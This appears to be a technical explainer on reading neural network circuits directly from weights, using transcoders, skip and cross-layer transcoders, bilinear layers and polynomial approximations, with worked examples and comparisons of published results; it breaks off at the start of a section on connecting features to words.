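# Reading neural network circuits from weights with transcoders and bilinear layers

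## What it means to read a circuit without an input

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. It usually explains a behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject, by identifying a circuit, which is the set of connected components in the network that carries out that behaviour. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe a cycle in which researchers split the network into parts, guess what each part does, test the guess against the network's behaviour, and repeat the process if the guess fails.

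In most work on circuits, researchers run a network on chosen inputs and measure what happens inside, so the findings hold, strictly speaking, only for those inputs. In a smaller body of work, they try to read circuits from the weights, the numbers that stay fixed once training ends. The two main ways to do this are to train a transcoder, which is a more readable replacement for a part of the network called an MLP layer, or to build the network with bilinear layers instead of MLP layers from the start, because researchers can decompose bilinear layers with linear algebra.

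### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of attention layers and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP layers process information within one position (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). An MLP layer multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, its neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original size.

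A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives; it adds to it. For one block of the network, which consists of an attention layer and then an MLP layer, the update is

x_mid = x_pre + attention(x_pre, and the vectors at earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

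That sum makes it possible to read a circuit from weights without a prompt. A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and a matrix applied to a sum gives the sum of the separate results. What layer 9 reads therefore includes a definite contribution from layer 3. Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrix with which an early layer writes by the matrix with which a later layer reads. The product is a table of "virtual weights" that connects the two layers directly, however many layers lie between them. Transformers also rescale the stream before each layer, and Elhage and colleagues fold this rescaling into the neighbouring matrices, up to a varying scale factor.

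This method doesn't work through MLP layers. Virtual weights describe the linear connection from one layer's output to another layer's input, but an MLP layer applies a nonlinear function between its input and output, so the same linear algebra doesn't apply there. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied toy transformers without MLP layers, reported much less success with transformers that have them, and called this a major weakness of their work.

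A second difficulty is deciding what the components of a circuit should be. Single neurons are mostly poor candidates because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. The residual stream is crowded too. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

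Researchers therefore look for features, meaning directions in the network's activations that each stand for one concept. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a wide network that takes an activation vector x, computes a long list of feature activations z, and rebuilds x from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  x ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding the activations accurately and penalises it for using many features at once, so only a few entries of z are active for any token. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the made-up example of "Sally threw the ball to me", where an SAE might split the activations on "me" into a personal-pronoun feature, an indirect-object feature and one for playing sports.

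An SAE identifies a model's features, but describing a circuit also requires the connections between them. The connections that cross an MLP layer are the hard ones to determine, since we need to know how much a feature before the layer drives a feature after it.

### Why the usual answer depends on the prompt

Patching is one way to test whether one feature affects a later one. The researcher runs the network on a prompt, replaces the earlier feature's activation with its value on another prompt, and observes how the later feature changes. In the subject-verb case, the two prompts might be "The book on the table" and "The books on the table", and the result would describe the effect for that pair of sentences.

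Gradients are cheaper. Let z be the activation of the earlier feature, z' that of the later feature and y the MLP layer's output. The input-times-gradient attribution is

z (∂z'/∂z) = z (∂z'/∂y) (∂y/∂z)

An earlier feature's contribution to a later one is its activation, z, multiplied by ∂y/∂z, the rate at which the later feature's activation, y, responds to it. It is fine for z to change from prompt to prompt, since a feature ought to count for more when it is more active. The problem, as Dunefsky and colleagues point out, is that ∂y/∂z changes too. It depends on the slopes of the layer's neurons, and each slope depends on everything else in the input.

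Suppose, as a toy example, that the layer has one neuron, which computes ReLU(2z + c − 3), where c is what the rest of the sentence contributes, and that z' equals the neuron's output. Keep z fixed at 1. If c is 0, the sum inside is −1, so the neuron is off, its slope is 0, and the attribution is 0. If c is 2, the sum is 1, the slope is 2, and the attribution is 2. The earlier feature was equally active and the weights were the same in both cases, but the attribution rose from 0 to 2 because another word changed. Patching gives a third value, since setting z to zero when c is 2 lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. A real MLP layer has hundreds or thousands of neurons, each with its own threshold, and an SAE feature is typically a blend of very many of them.

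An example in the same paper illustrates this problem. Suppose a researcher wants to know what triggers some feature after an MLP layer, and patching on one prompt shows that an earlier feature for Polish surnames matters. A feature for English surnames might also have triggered the later feature, which would mean that it responds to surnames in general and the prompt just happened to contain a Polish one. There may also be prompts on which the Polish-surname feature fires and the later feature does not. Patching on one prompt cannot rule out either possibility, and patching on more prompts still doesn't establish what happens on prompts the researcher hasn't tested.

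The natural fix is to average the attributions over many prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues object that this discards how much a connection matters on any single prompt. A connection that contributes 10 on one prompt in a hundred and nothing on the rest has the same average, 0.1, as one that contributes 0.1 on every prompt, though the two are very different mechanisms. The average also still depends on inputs, because it is calculated from a particular set of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat such a circuit as a statistical estimate, produced by a procedure that aggregates scores from individual inputs and then selects components under settings the researcher chose. The circuit depends on that procedure as well as on the model, and they find that papers seldom report how uncertain it is.

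Even prompts for the same task can have very different circuits. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied this in two small language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They took 1,000 prompts for one task, written from different sentence templates, found a circuit for each prompt, and measured how many connections each pair of circuits shared. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between circuits in different groups. Templates also made a difference on the two other tasks they tried, and in both models. Since nobody can list all the ways of phrasing a task, Wu and colleagues conclude that it may not be possible to find a complete circuit for one. Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits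 in Language Models*, used a different method and got a similar result for indirect object identification, the task of working out which person named in a sentence is the recipient. Their per-prompt circuits formed distinct clusters, with different mechanisms for picking out the name.

Some evidence is less discouraging. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how a model comes to encode concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, and found that the graphs for different prompts diverge at the edges but share a core of recurring features. This is an easier test than comparing whole circuits, because the core consists of features already found to predict the concept well. The results are also compatible, since a model could reuse the same features across phrasings but route information between them differently.

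Both groups of circuits in GPT-2 small are in the same set of weights, and the template determines which group is in use. Reading the weights directly is attractive because, in principle, they contain every circuit, including those that no test prompt activated.

### Two remedies and their prices

The weights of an ordinary MLP layer do not change with the input, but the layer lacks a short description, valid for all inputs, of how an input feature affects an output feature.

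Dunefsky and colleagues train a transcoder to stand in for an MLP layer. It receives the layer's input and learns to reproduce its output, using many features of which few are active at once. A transcoder feature connects the layer's input to its output, whereas an SAE feature represents activations on only one side of the layer. With transcoders in place, a feature's direct contribution to a feature in a later layer is the product of the earlier feature's activation, which varies with the prompt, and a connection strength, which depends only on the weights. This shows both the general connection and its importance on a single prompt, without any averaging. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), a separate project, also used trained dictionaries to make the paths through MLP layers linear.

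This helps with the surname puzzle. A researcher can rank every earlier feature by the strength of its connection to the later one, and if features for English surnames activate it as strongly as the Polish-surname feature does, they will be near the top of the list. It is harder to say when the Polish-surname feature would fail to trigger the later feature. A researcher can see from the weights which features inhibit the later one, but whether the total input clears the threshold depends on the prompt.

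A transcoder only approximates the layer it replaces, and the error may contain something important. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with an elaborate kind of transcoder. On their test prompts, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original about half the time, and they warn that it may use different mechanisms. Adding the missing error back in as a constant makes the two models agree. But the error is different for every input, so the corrected model behaves identically to the original "only on the given input" (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). The correction therefore reintroduces the dependence on the input that the transcoder was meant to remove.

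Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, change the network instead. They use bilinear layers, which multiply two linear maps of the input element by element and have no other nonlinearity. Each output is therefore a sum of products of pairs of input components, with fixed coefficients. The layer's slope still varies with the input, because the effect of one factor in a product depends on the other. But one table of these coefficients describes the layer on all inputs, and the decomposition that Pearce and colleagues apply to the table computes exactly what the layer computes.

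The bilinear approach requires training a network with bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues demonstrate it on a public puzzle about an image classifier whose labelling rule other researchers had to reverse-engineer with some effort. They recover the rule from weights alone, but the weights are those of a bilinear model, and they say the method does not work on the original architecture. Bilinear layers therefore give an exact account, but of a different network from the one we want to understand. For models already in use, only the approximate account from transcoders is available.

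### Three things "input-independent" can mean

Papers in this area call their results "input-independent" or "input-invariant", and the phrase can carry any of three claims:

- The strength of a connection is fixed once training ends.
- The features at either end of the connection were found without data.
- The connection matters when the network runs on real data.

Fixed strength is the easiest property to establish and the least informative. The dot product of two random directions in the residual stream is also the same for every prompt, but it is meaningless. Connections that pass through attention don't have a fixed strength, because attention varies with the prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image-generating transformer, notes that connections are fixed only on paths through MLP layers. Its circuit graphs are still specific to a prompt because the method freezes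 attention separately for each one.

Transcoders, like SAEs, learn their features from data. Training one requires running the original network on a large body of text, and a different body of text, or a heavier penalty on active features, could yield different features with different connections between them. The activations of both transcoder and SAE features change with the input, while the product of two transcoder features' weight vectors stays constant. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) describes this product correctly, but it also draws a false distinction between SAEs, which it says extract input-dependent features, and transcoders, which it says extract "input-invariant features". Bilinear layers come closer to providing features without data, at least in image classifiers, where Pearce and colleagues start from the model's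 own output direction for each class and find the patterns that feed it without using any images. For language models, they also take their features from dictionaries trained on activations.

A reader cannot tell from the weights alone whether a connection matters on real data. A connection contributes only when the earlier feature is active, and it makes a difference only if the later feature is at or near its threshold. Ameisen and colleagues found that features which never fire together on real text can still have large fixed weights between them, because the model packs millions of features into one stream. These weights can be computed exactly, but the network never uses them. Telling them apart from the useful ones generally requires data.

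## Choosing and training a layer whose weights can be read

To read connections from weights, researchers can fit a transcoder to an existing model or train a new model with bilinear layers. They can also make an existing model's layers bilinear, either by training the model further or by calculating the quadratic function closest to each layer.

### Fitting a transcoder to an MLP layer

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but a different target, the MLP layer's output. For an input x to the layer, Dunefsky and colleagues compute

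z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Row i of W_enc is the encoder vector of feature i, and the further x points along it, the more active the feature is. Column i of W_dec is the feature's decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation.

Training adjusts these weights to minimise

L(x) = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared error in the layer's output. The second is the sum of all feature activations (an L1 penalty), and the constant λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The sum is a substitute for the number of active features, which would be the ideal penalty but changes only in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient for training.

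As a side effect, the substitute penalises strong activations as well as numerous ones. If a single feature has a decoder vector of length 1 and its correct activation is t, the loss (a − t)² + λa is smallest at a = t − λ/2, so the trained feature always activates a little too weakly.

Scale also matters when we read the weights. If we halve a feature's encoder vector and bias and double its decoder vector, the transcoder computes the same function. The feature's activation halves, but every connection strength we calculate from its decoder vector doubles. Comparing raw strengths across features therefore makes sense only if training kept the decoder vectors the same length, or if we also know how active each feature usually is.

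Two measurements show how good a transcoder is. The first, mean L0, is the average number of features active on a token. The second is how much the model's cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of next-token prediction error, rises when the transcoder replaces the original layer. For scale, Dunefsky and colleagues also record the loss of the original model and the loss when the layer outputs its average value on every token. A useful transcoder has a low L0 and a loss close to the original model's on this scale. Both measurements concern one layer at a time, but errors can build up when transcoders replace every layer at once.

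Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders for GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B on 60 million tokens of web text. Each transcoder had 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions (24,576 for GPT-2 small and 65,536 for Pythia-1.4B), which made it about eight times as wide as the MLP layer it imitates. Training a transcoder on one A100 GPU took about half an hour for GPT-2 small and 3.5 hours for Pythia-1.4B.

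That is little compute, but the figures leave out tuning. Finding good settings for the full set of GPT-2 small transcoders, one per layer, took about 200 more runs. At half an hour each, that is about 100 hours, compared with six hours to train the final twelve transcoders.

### Do transcoders cost anything compared with SAEs?

The fixed connections between transcoder features would be less useful if those features were much harder to understand than SAE features, or reproduced the layer much less accurately.

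Dunefsky and colleagues trained several SAEs and transcoders on each of the three models, with different values of λ, and plotted added loss against sparsity. The transcoders matched or beat the SAEs in every case, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. However, the team had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for the SAEs. They acknowledge that better settings might have put the SAEs ahead.

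To compare interpretability, they shuffled together 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They read the passages that most strongly activated each feature and recorded whether they could see a pattern, without knowing which dictionary the feature came from. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, with 8 doubtful in each group. A gap of three in fifty could easily be chance. But 16 of the interpretable SAE features, and only 6 of the transcoder ones, simply fired on a particular token whatever the context. Excluding those leaves 35 transcoder features and 22 SAE features. The two dictionaries were well matched, with 44 and 48 active features per token and almost the same loss, but the comparison covered only one layer of one model.

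*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports a larger comparison. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature from 40 examples that activated it, then used the explanation to predict whether the feature would be active on other examples. For Pythia-160M, with 32 active features per token, the predictions scored 70.2% for SAE features and 78.7% for transcoder features. This is stronger evidence than 41 against 38 because it covers about 500 features per dictionary. However, the score measures how well a language model can describe a feature, which may not reflect how useful the feature is in a circuit.

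Paulo and colleagues did not reproduce the transcoders' advantage on added loss. Putting the SAE into Pythia-160M raised the loss by 1.10%, while the plain transcoder raised it by 1.23%. When they allowed 64 active features, the increases were 0.79% and 1.46%. Oddly, the transcoder did worse when allowed more active features, possibly because of a poor training run. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) concludes more generally that plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct less well than SAEs.

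One would expect this, because the transcoder has the harder task of computing the target vector from a different one, while the SAE receives the target itself as input. However, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a controlled test in which the transcoder outperformed the SAE on every metric in every configuration. The test used a transformer in which each MLP output is by construction a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, so a correct sparse description exists. Ordinary MLP layers lack this guarantee. For real language models, transcoder features seem at least as interpretable as SAE features, and which method is more accurate seems to depend on how each was trained.

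Transcoders also share a fault of SAEs called feature absorption. A dictionary may contain a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". The general feature may then fail to activate on "lion" because the specific one already covers it. Paulo and colleagues found this about as often in transcoders as in SAEs. The connections of the "starts with L" feature can therefore look complete and still leave out some words that start with L.

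### Setting the number of active features directly

Paulo and colleagues replaced ReLU and the L1 penalty with TopK, a function that keeps the k largest entries of W_enc x + b_enc and sets the rest to zero. Researchers can set the sparsity directly by choosing k (the paper tried 32, 64 and 128) instead of searching for a λ that produces it. Removing the L1 penalty also means that training no longer shrinks the activations to reduce that penalty.

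TopK makes the features' thresholds harder to read from the weights. With ReLU, a feature fires when its encoder vector's dot product with x exceeds a fixed number, which we can read from the bias. With TopK, a feature fires when its score is among the k highest. Suppose k is 1 and two features have scores of 5 and 4, so only the first fires. If a change elsewhere in the sentence lowers the first score to 3, the second feature fires, although its own score is still 4. The connection strengths are still fixed, but we can no longer work out from them how much total input a feature needs to fire. This gives researchers who want to reason about thresholds from the weights some reason to stay with ReLU, though those who mainly want to avoid tuning will prefer TopK.

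### Adding a linear bypass

A transcoder with few active features has trouble approximating the roughly linear part of an MLP layer. For a fixed set of active features, the transcoder is a linear map plus a constant, and the map's rank (the number of independent directions it can write to) is at most the number of active features. With 32 active features in a model 768 dimensions wide, the transcoder can write to at most 32 directions on each token. The MLP layer's own map typically has a much higher rank.

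Paulo and colleagues therefore add a matrix that carries the input straight to the output:

f(x) = W_2 TopK(W_1 x + b_1) + W_skip x + b_2

They call this a skip transcoder. W_2 and W_skip start at zero and b_2 starts at the layer's average output, so the transcoder initially returns that average for every input. They trained on 8 billion tokens, over a hundred times as many as Dunefsky and colleagues used. In Pythia-160M with 32 active features, the bypass cut the added loss from 1.23% to 0.73%, below the SAE's 1.10%, and interpretability scores rose slightly. In Gemma 2 2B, the skip transcoder added 0.53% to the loss and the SAE added 1.60%.

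The bypass clearly improves accuracy, but it changes what the remaining weights mean. Suppose an input component a produces an output of 2a in most contexts and 3a inside quotation marks. A skip transcoder can send 2a through the bypass and use one feature for the extra a inside quotation marks. If we read only the features, we find a third of the effect in quotations and none of it elsewhere. A feature's decoder vector now describes how the layer differs from a linear map, and the linear map itself is not broken down into features.

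Connections between distant layers change too. Let u be the decoder vector of an early feature and v the encoder vector of a later one. Ignoring attention and the rescaling before each layer, their direct connection is the dot product v·u. If a skip transcoder replaces one MLP layer between them, the early feature also reaches the later one through that layer's bypass, and the total becomes

v·u + v·(W_skip u) = v·(I + W_skip)u

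where I is the identity matrix. This number is still the same for every input, which is the property we wanted. But each further layer doubles the number of routes, so ten intervening layers give 1,024 of them. Their sum is easy to compute by multiplying matrices, and hard to explain, because a dense matrix has no labelled parts. Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of W_skip to future work, and they ran no circuit experiments. They expect skip transcoders to be better for circuits because the error is smaller, which is plausible for tracing a single prompt. For reading weights alone, I + W_skip would itself need an explanation.

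### Writing to several layers at once

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and help to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ and a^ℓ the vector of feature activations there, then

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

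JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The vector ŷ^ℓ is the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty of the form tanh(c‖W_dec,i‖a_i) for each active feature i, where W_dec,i is the concatenation of the feature's decoder vectors. The tanh levels off, so the penalty hardly grows once a feature is strongly active. Multiplying the activation a_i by the decoder length prevents training from reducing the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to compensate.

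This arrangement greatly simplifies the circuits. With one transcoder per layer, a concept that several consecutive MLP layers help to write needs a feature in each layer, so the circuit contains a chain of near-copies. A CLT can represent the concept with one feature.

Training a CLT takes a lot of compute, though. The 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has 17 MLP layers, so a CLT for it needs 153 decoder matrices, where separate transcoders would need 17. They trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for this model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model made by Anthropic. They judge the simpler circuits worth the extra compute, but say that per-layer transcoders, or even plain neurons, can replace the CLT in their method and still give useful insights.

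A CLT feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so its direct connection to a later feature through the residual stream is a sum. We take the decoder vectors for every layer from the source up to the one just before the target, and add up their dot products with the target's encoder vector. Suppose a feature at layer 3 contributes 0.5 through layer 3, 0.3 through layer 4 and −0.6 through layer 5. Its connection to a target at layer 6 is 0.2, so a small total can come from large contributions that cancel. A target at layer 5 with the same encoder vector would receive 0.8, because the negative contribution is written too late to reach it.

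Cross-layer writing can also leave out a step that the original model takes. If the MLP at layer 5 responds to concept A by writing B, and the MLP at layer 6 responds to B by writing C, a single CLT feature for A can write B at layer 5 and C at layer 6. The CLT's weights then show a connection from A to C and none from B to C. On ordinary text the CLT and the original model give the same outputs, but if something removes B after layer 5, the original model stops writing C while the CLT still writes it. A CLT suits a researcher who wants short circuits across a deep model and has the compute to train one. The weights of a per-layer transcoder are more direct evidence of what a particular MLP layer does with its own input.

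### Building the model with bilinear layers

Most current language models have already moved away from the simple MLP layer. They use a gated layer, which multiplies the input by two matrices instead of one and combines the results. The most common version is SwiGLU, which *If you're interpreting <1B parameter models, you should use a tensor transformer*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists as the choice in DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. A bilinear layer is the same thing without the gate's nonlinear function:

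SwiGLU(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ swish(Vx))

Bilinear(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

Here ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors, and P is the matrix that returns the result to the size of the stream. The function swish(u) is u multiplied by its sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. If one entry of Wx is 2 and the matching entry of Vx is 3, the bilinear layer produces 6 and SwiGLU about 5.7. If the entry of Vx is −3 instead, the bilinear layer produces −6 and SwiGLU only about −0.3, because the sigmoid is close to 0 at −3.

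Training a bilinear layer doesn't require storing its table of coefficients, called the bilinear tensor. For a stream of 512 dimensions, the tensor would have 512³ entries, or about 134 million, whereas W, V and P with 2,048 hidden units have about 3 million in total. In a comment under the LessWrong post *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, its author gives this size difference as the official reason for using three matrices, but admits to simply following earlier work.

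A purely bilinear layer can represent only products of pairs, so it has no way to pass on a single input component in proportion. Adding biases solves this:

(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = Wx ⊙ Vx + c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx + b ⊙ c

The first term on the right contains the interactions, the next two are linear and the last is constant. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) gets the same effect by appending a constant 1 to the input. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because doing so did not hurt performance. The exception was the image-classifier puzzle, where the model had to compare a similarity score with a learned threshold and did much better with biases.

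To measure the effect of removing the gate, Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer transformers of about 30 million parameters, with either bilinear or SwiGLU layers, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After equal numbers of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, and the SwiGLU model needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear one. After equal training time, the losses were almost the same (1.337 and 1.336) because bilinear layers are quicker to compute, though they note that more efficient code could change this result. If data are plentiful and the code stays as it is, removing the gate barely increases the loss, at least in a model this small and on text this simple.

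The evidence from larger models is encouraging but thin. Pearce and colleagues trained bilinear models of 162 million and 335 million parameters on about 32 billion tokens of web text, mainly to study their features. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* compares how soon four models of about 500 million parameters reached a loss of 3.0, and found bilinear and SwiGLU layers roughly equal. In earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small, the models with bilinear parts had done much worse. The author doubts that the difference means bilinear models improve with scale, and suspects that the training code was over-tuned to standard models of the smaller size. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues state that bilinear transformers perform comparably to standard ones, but they rely on these earlier results, and their own language model has only two layers.

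Theory also gives some reason for caution about bilinear layers. *Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (2026) shows that when a layer with P parameters approximates a function of one variable, the error falls as 1/P² for an ordinary MLP and as 1/P³ for a gated layer. The gated layer's advantage depends on its gate, which lets each hidden unit switch on at a different point and add its own piece of curve. A bilinear layer has no such gate, so every unit contributes a quadratic over the whole line, and the sum is still a quadratic however many units there are. A bilinear network gets more complicated functions from depth, since two layers in sequence can produce fourth powers and three can produce eighth powers. The TinyStories result suggests that six layers are enough for simple stories.

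### Making an existing model bilinear

SwiGLU and bilinear layers differ only in the gate, so a model can move from one to the other by gradually removing it. Swish is defined as swish(u) = u · sigmoid(βu), and many models use β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always one half, so swish halves its input, and P can absorb the factor of two.

Pearce and colleagues did this to TinyLlama-1.1B, a language model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β steadily from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens, then trained for another 280 million. The converted model's final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same 400 million tokens with β unchanged, and the gap was still shrinking. They had only enough computing power to try one schedule, on one graphics processor, so tuning the schedule would probably reduce the loss.

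This is an impressive result for about one ten-thousandth of the original training. The method requires a gated layer, so it doesn't apply to GPT-2, whose MLP layers have no second matrix to multiply by. The experiment also measured loss, which doesn't show whether the circuits stayed the same. Training the model to predict text without its gates may have rearranged its computations, so a circuit found in the converted model is at best a good guess about TinyLlama.

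In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) leave the network unchanged and calculate the polynomial that best approximates its MLP. The best polynomial depends on how the inputs are distributed. They use a Gaussian with a given mean and covariance because it assumes the least beyond those two quantities.

In the linear case, the best slope matrix is the covariance between output and input multiplied by the inverse of the input's covariance. With Gaussian inputs, a result called Stein's lemma gives the part that involves a neuron's activation function φ. For neuron i with total input y_i,

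Cov(φ(y_i), x_j) = Cov(y_i, x_j) · E[φ′(y_i)]

where E denotes the average over inputs and φ′ is the slope of φ. For ReLU the slope is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so its average is the fraction of inputs on which the neuron is on. The best linear approximation therefore keeps the layer's two weight matrices and replaces each neuron with multiplication by that fraction. This is another average over inputs, so it cannot show that one feature's effect depends on another.

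A quadratic approximation recovers part of that dependence because it includes products of inputs. For a single ReLU neuron whose total input y has mean 0 and variance 1, the best quadratic is about 0.20 + 0.50y + 0.20y². This quadratic explains 97% of the variance in the neuron's output, compared with 73% for the best straight line. It is wrong in a predictable way far from the centre, such as at y = −5, where the neuron outputs 0 and the quadratic gives about 2.7.

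Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a network with one hidden layer that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs, even at the end of its training. They modelled the images as a mixture of Gaussians, one for each digit. The exact quadratic solution for a mixture required too much computation, since 784 pixels give about 308,000 pairwise products, so they got the approximation by starting from the solution for a single Gaussian and improving it with ordinary training on samples from the mixture.

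They also checked whether the approximation identifies input directions that the original network uses. They found the directions that mattered most to the linear version and removed them from the test images. Removing four directions brought the original network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten brought it close to guessing, although a person could still read the digits. This is good causal evidence for a small image classifier. The formulas extend to gated layers such as SwiGLU, but a Gaussian poorly describes the inputs to a language model's layers, which contain features that are usually inactive and occasionally strong. A quadratic also approximates ReLU worst in those rare, strong cases.

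The table compares the options. "Exact" refers to what follows from the trained weights alone, apart from the rescaling before each layer.

| Choice | Network that the result explains | Data and training needed | What is exact | What is approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transcoder | The existing model | Text run through the model; 60 million tokens and 0.5 to 3.5 hours per layer in the 2024 experiments | Direct connections between transcoder features | The MLP layer's output |
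| Skip transcoder | The existing model | As above, with 8 billion tokens in the 2025 experiments | Connections between features, including routes through the bypass | The layer's output, with a smaller error; the bypass has no labelled features |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The existing model | Joint training across all layers, with up to 30 million features | Direct connections, each summed over the layers a feature writes to | All MLP outputs, and possibly the order of the steps |
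| Bilinear layers from the start | The new bilinear model only | Full training of a language model | Each bilinear layer's whole computation | Nothing within the layer |
| Fading out the gate | The converted model; the original only by analogy | A gated model and further training, 400 million tokens for TinyLlama-1.1B | Each converted layer's whole computation | The match with the original model |
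| Polynomial approximation | The existing model | Mean and covariance of the inputs; some training for the quadratic fit to a mixture | The polynomial's own coefficients | The layer's output, worst on unusual inputs |

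## Computing connections between transcoder features from weights

Once every MLP layer has a transcoder, a researcher can calculate the direct connection between any two features with a single dot product. This works because the residual stream is a sum of everything earlier layers have written, and a transcoder's output is a sum of its features' contributions.

### Deriving the strength of a connection

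Take a feature in a later layer as the target. Let v be its encoder vector, b its bias, and x the residual stream on one token as the later layer reads it. The target's activation is

z′ = ReLU(v·x + b)

Dunefsky and colleagues assume the target is active, so ReLU leaves its input unchanged and z′ = v·x + b. Since x is a sum of earlier outputs, an earlier MLP layer with output m contributes v·m to the target.

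The next step is to replace m with the output of that layer's transcoder. This output is the sum of the features' decoder vectors u_1, u_2 and so on, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant bias c:

v·m ≈ z_1(v·u_1) + z_2(v·u_2) + … + v·c

The contribution of earlier feature i to the target is therefore

z_i (v·u_i)

The activation z_i depends on the input. The dot product v·u_i, the virtual weight between the two features, depends only on the two trained transcoders. The terms b and v·c are also the same for every prompt.

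As Dunefsky and colleagues point out, this is still input-times-gradient attribution. However, the gradient along the direct path is now v·u_i, which is constant as long as the target is active.

Multiplying one layer's encoder matrix by an earlier layer's decoder matrix gives all the virtual weights between the two layers. With 24,576 features per layer, as in the GPT-2 small transcoders, the resulting matrix has about 600 million entries, and the matrices for all 66 pairs of layers have about 40 billion in total. Calculating the entries for one target feature is usually enough, and this requires only that feature's encoder vector and the decoder matrices of the earlier layers.

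### A worked example

Suppose the stream has three dimensions. The target's encoder vector is (1, 0, −1) and its bias is −1. Source A has the decoder vector (2, 1, 0), and source B has (1, 0, 3). The virtual weights are

A to target: (1 × 2) + (0 × 1) + (−1 × 0) = 2

B to target: (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) + (−1 × 3) = −2

If nothing else writes to the stream, the target behaves as follows.

| Activation of A | Activation of B | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Total with bias | Target's activation |
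|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | −6 | −1 | 0 |

The target stops firing when B reaches 3, even though the weights and A's contribution are the same in all three rows. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* calls this constancy "edge invariance". If a target's main source is active on a new input, we can largely expect the target to be active too, unless features with negative connections to it are also active.

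With so few sources, the weights give the exact rule for when the target fires. The total is 2 × A − 2 × B − 1, so the target fires whenever A exceeds B by more than 0.5. A real target has thousands of possible sources, and its rule has a term for each.

A contribution of 6 also doesn't mean that removing A would lower the target by 6. In the second row, switching A off lowers the total to −5, but the target falls only from 1 to 0. In the third row, switching A off doesn't change the target. The contributions add up exactly before ReLU, so an experiment that measures the target after ReLU can find an effect smaller than the contribution.

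### Connecting features to words

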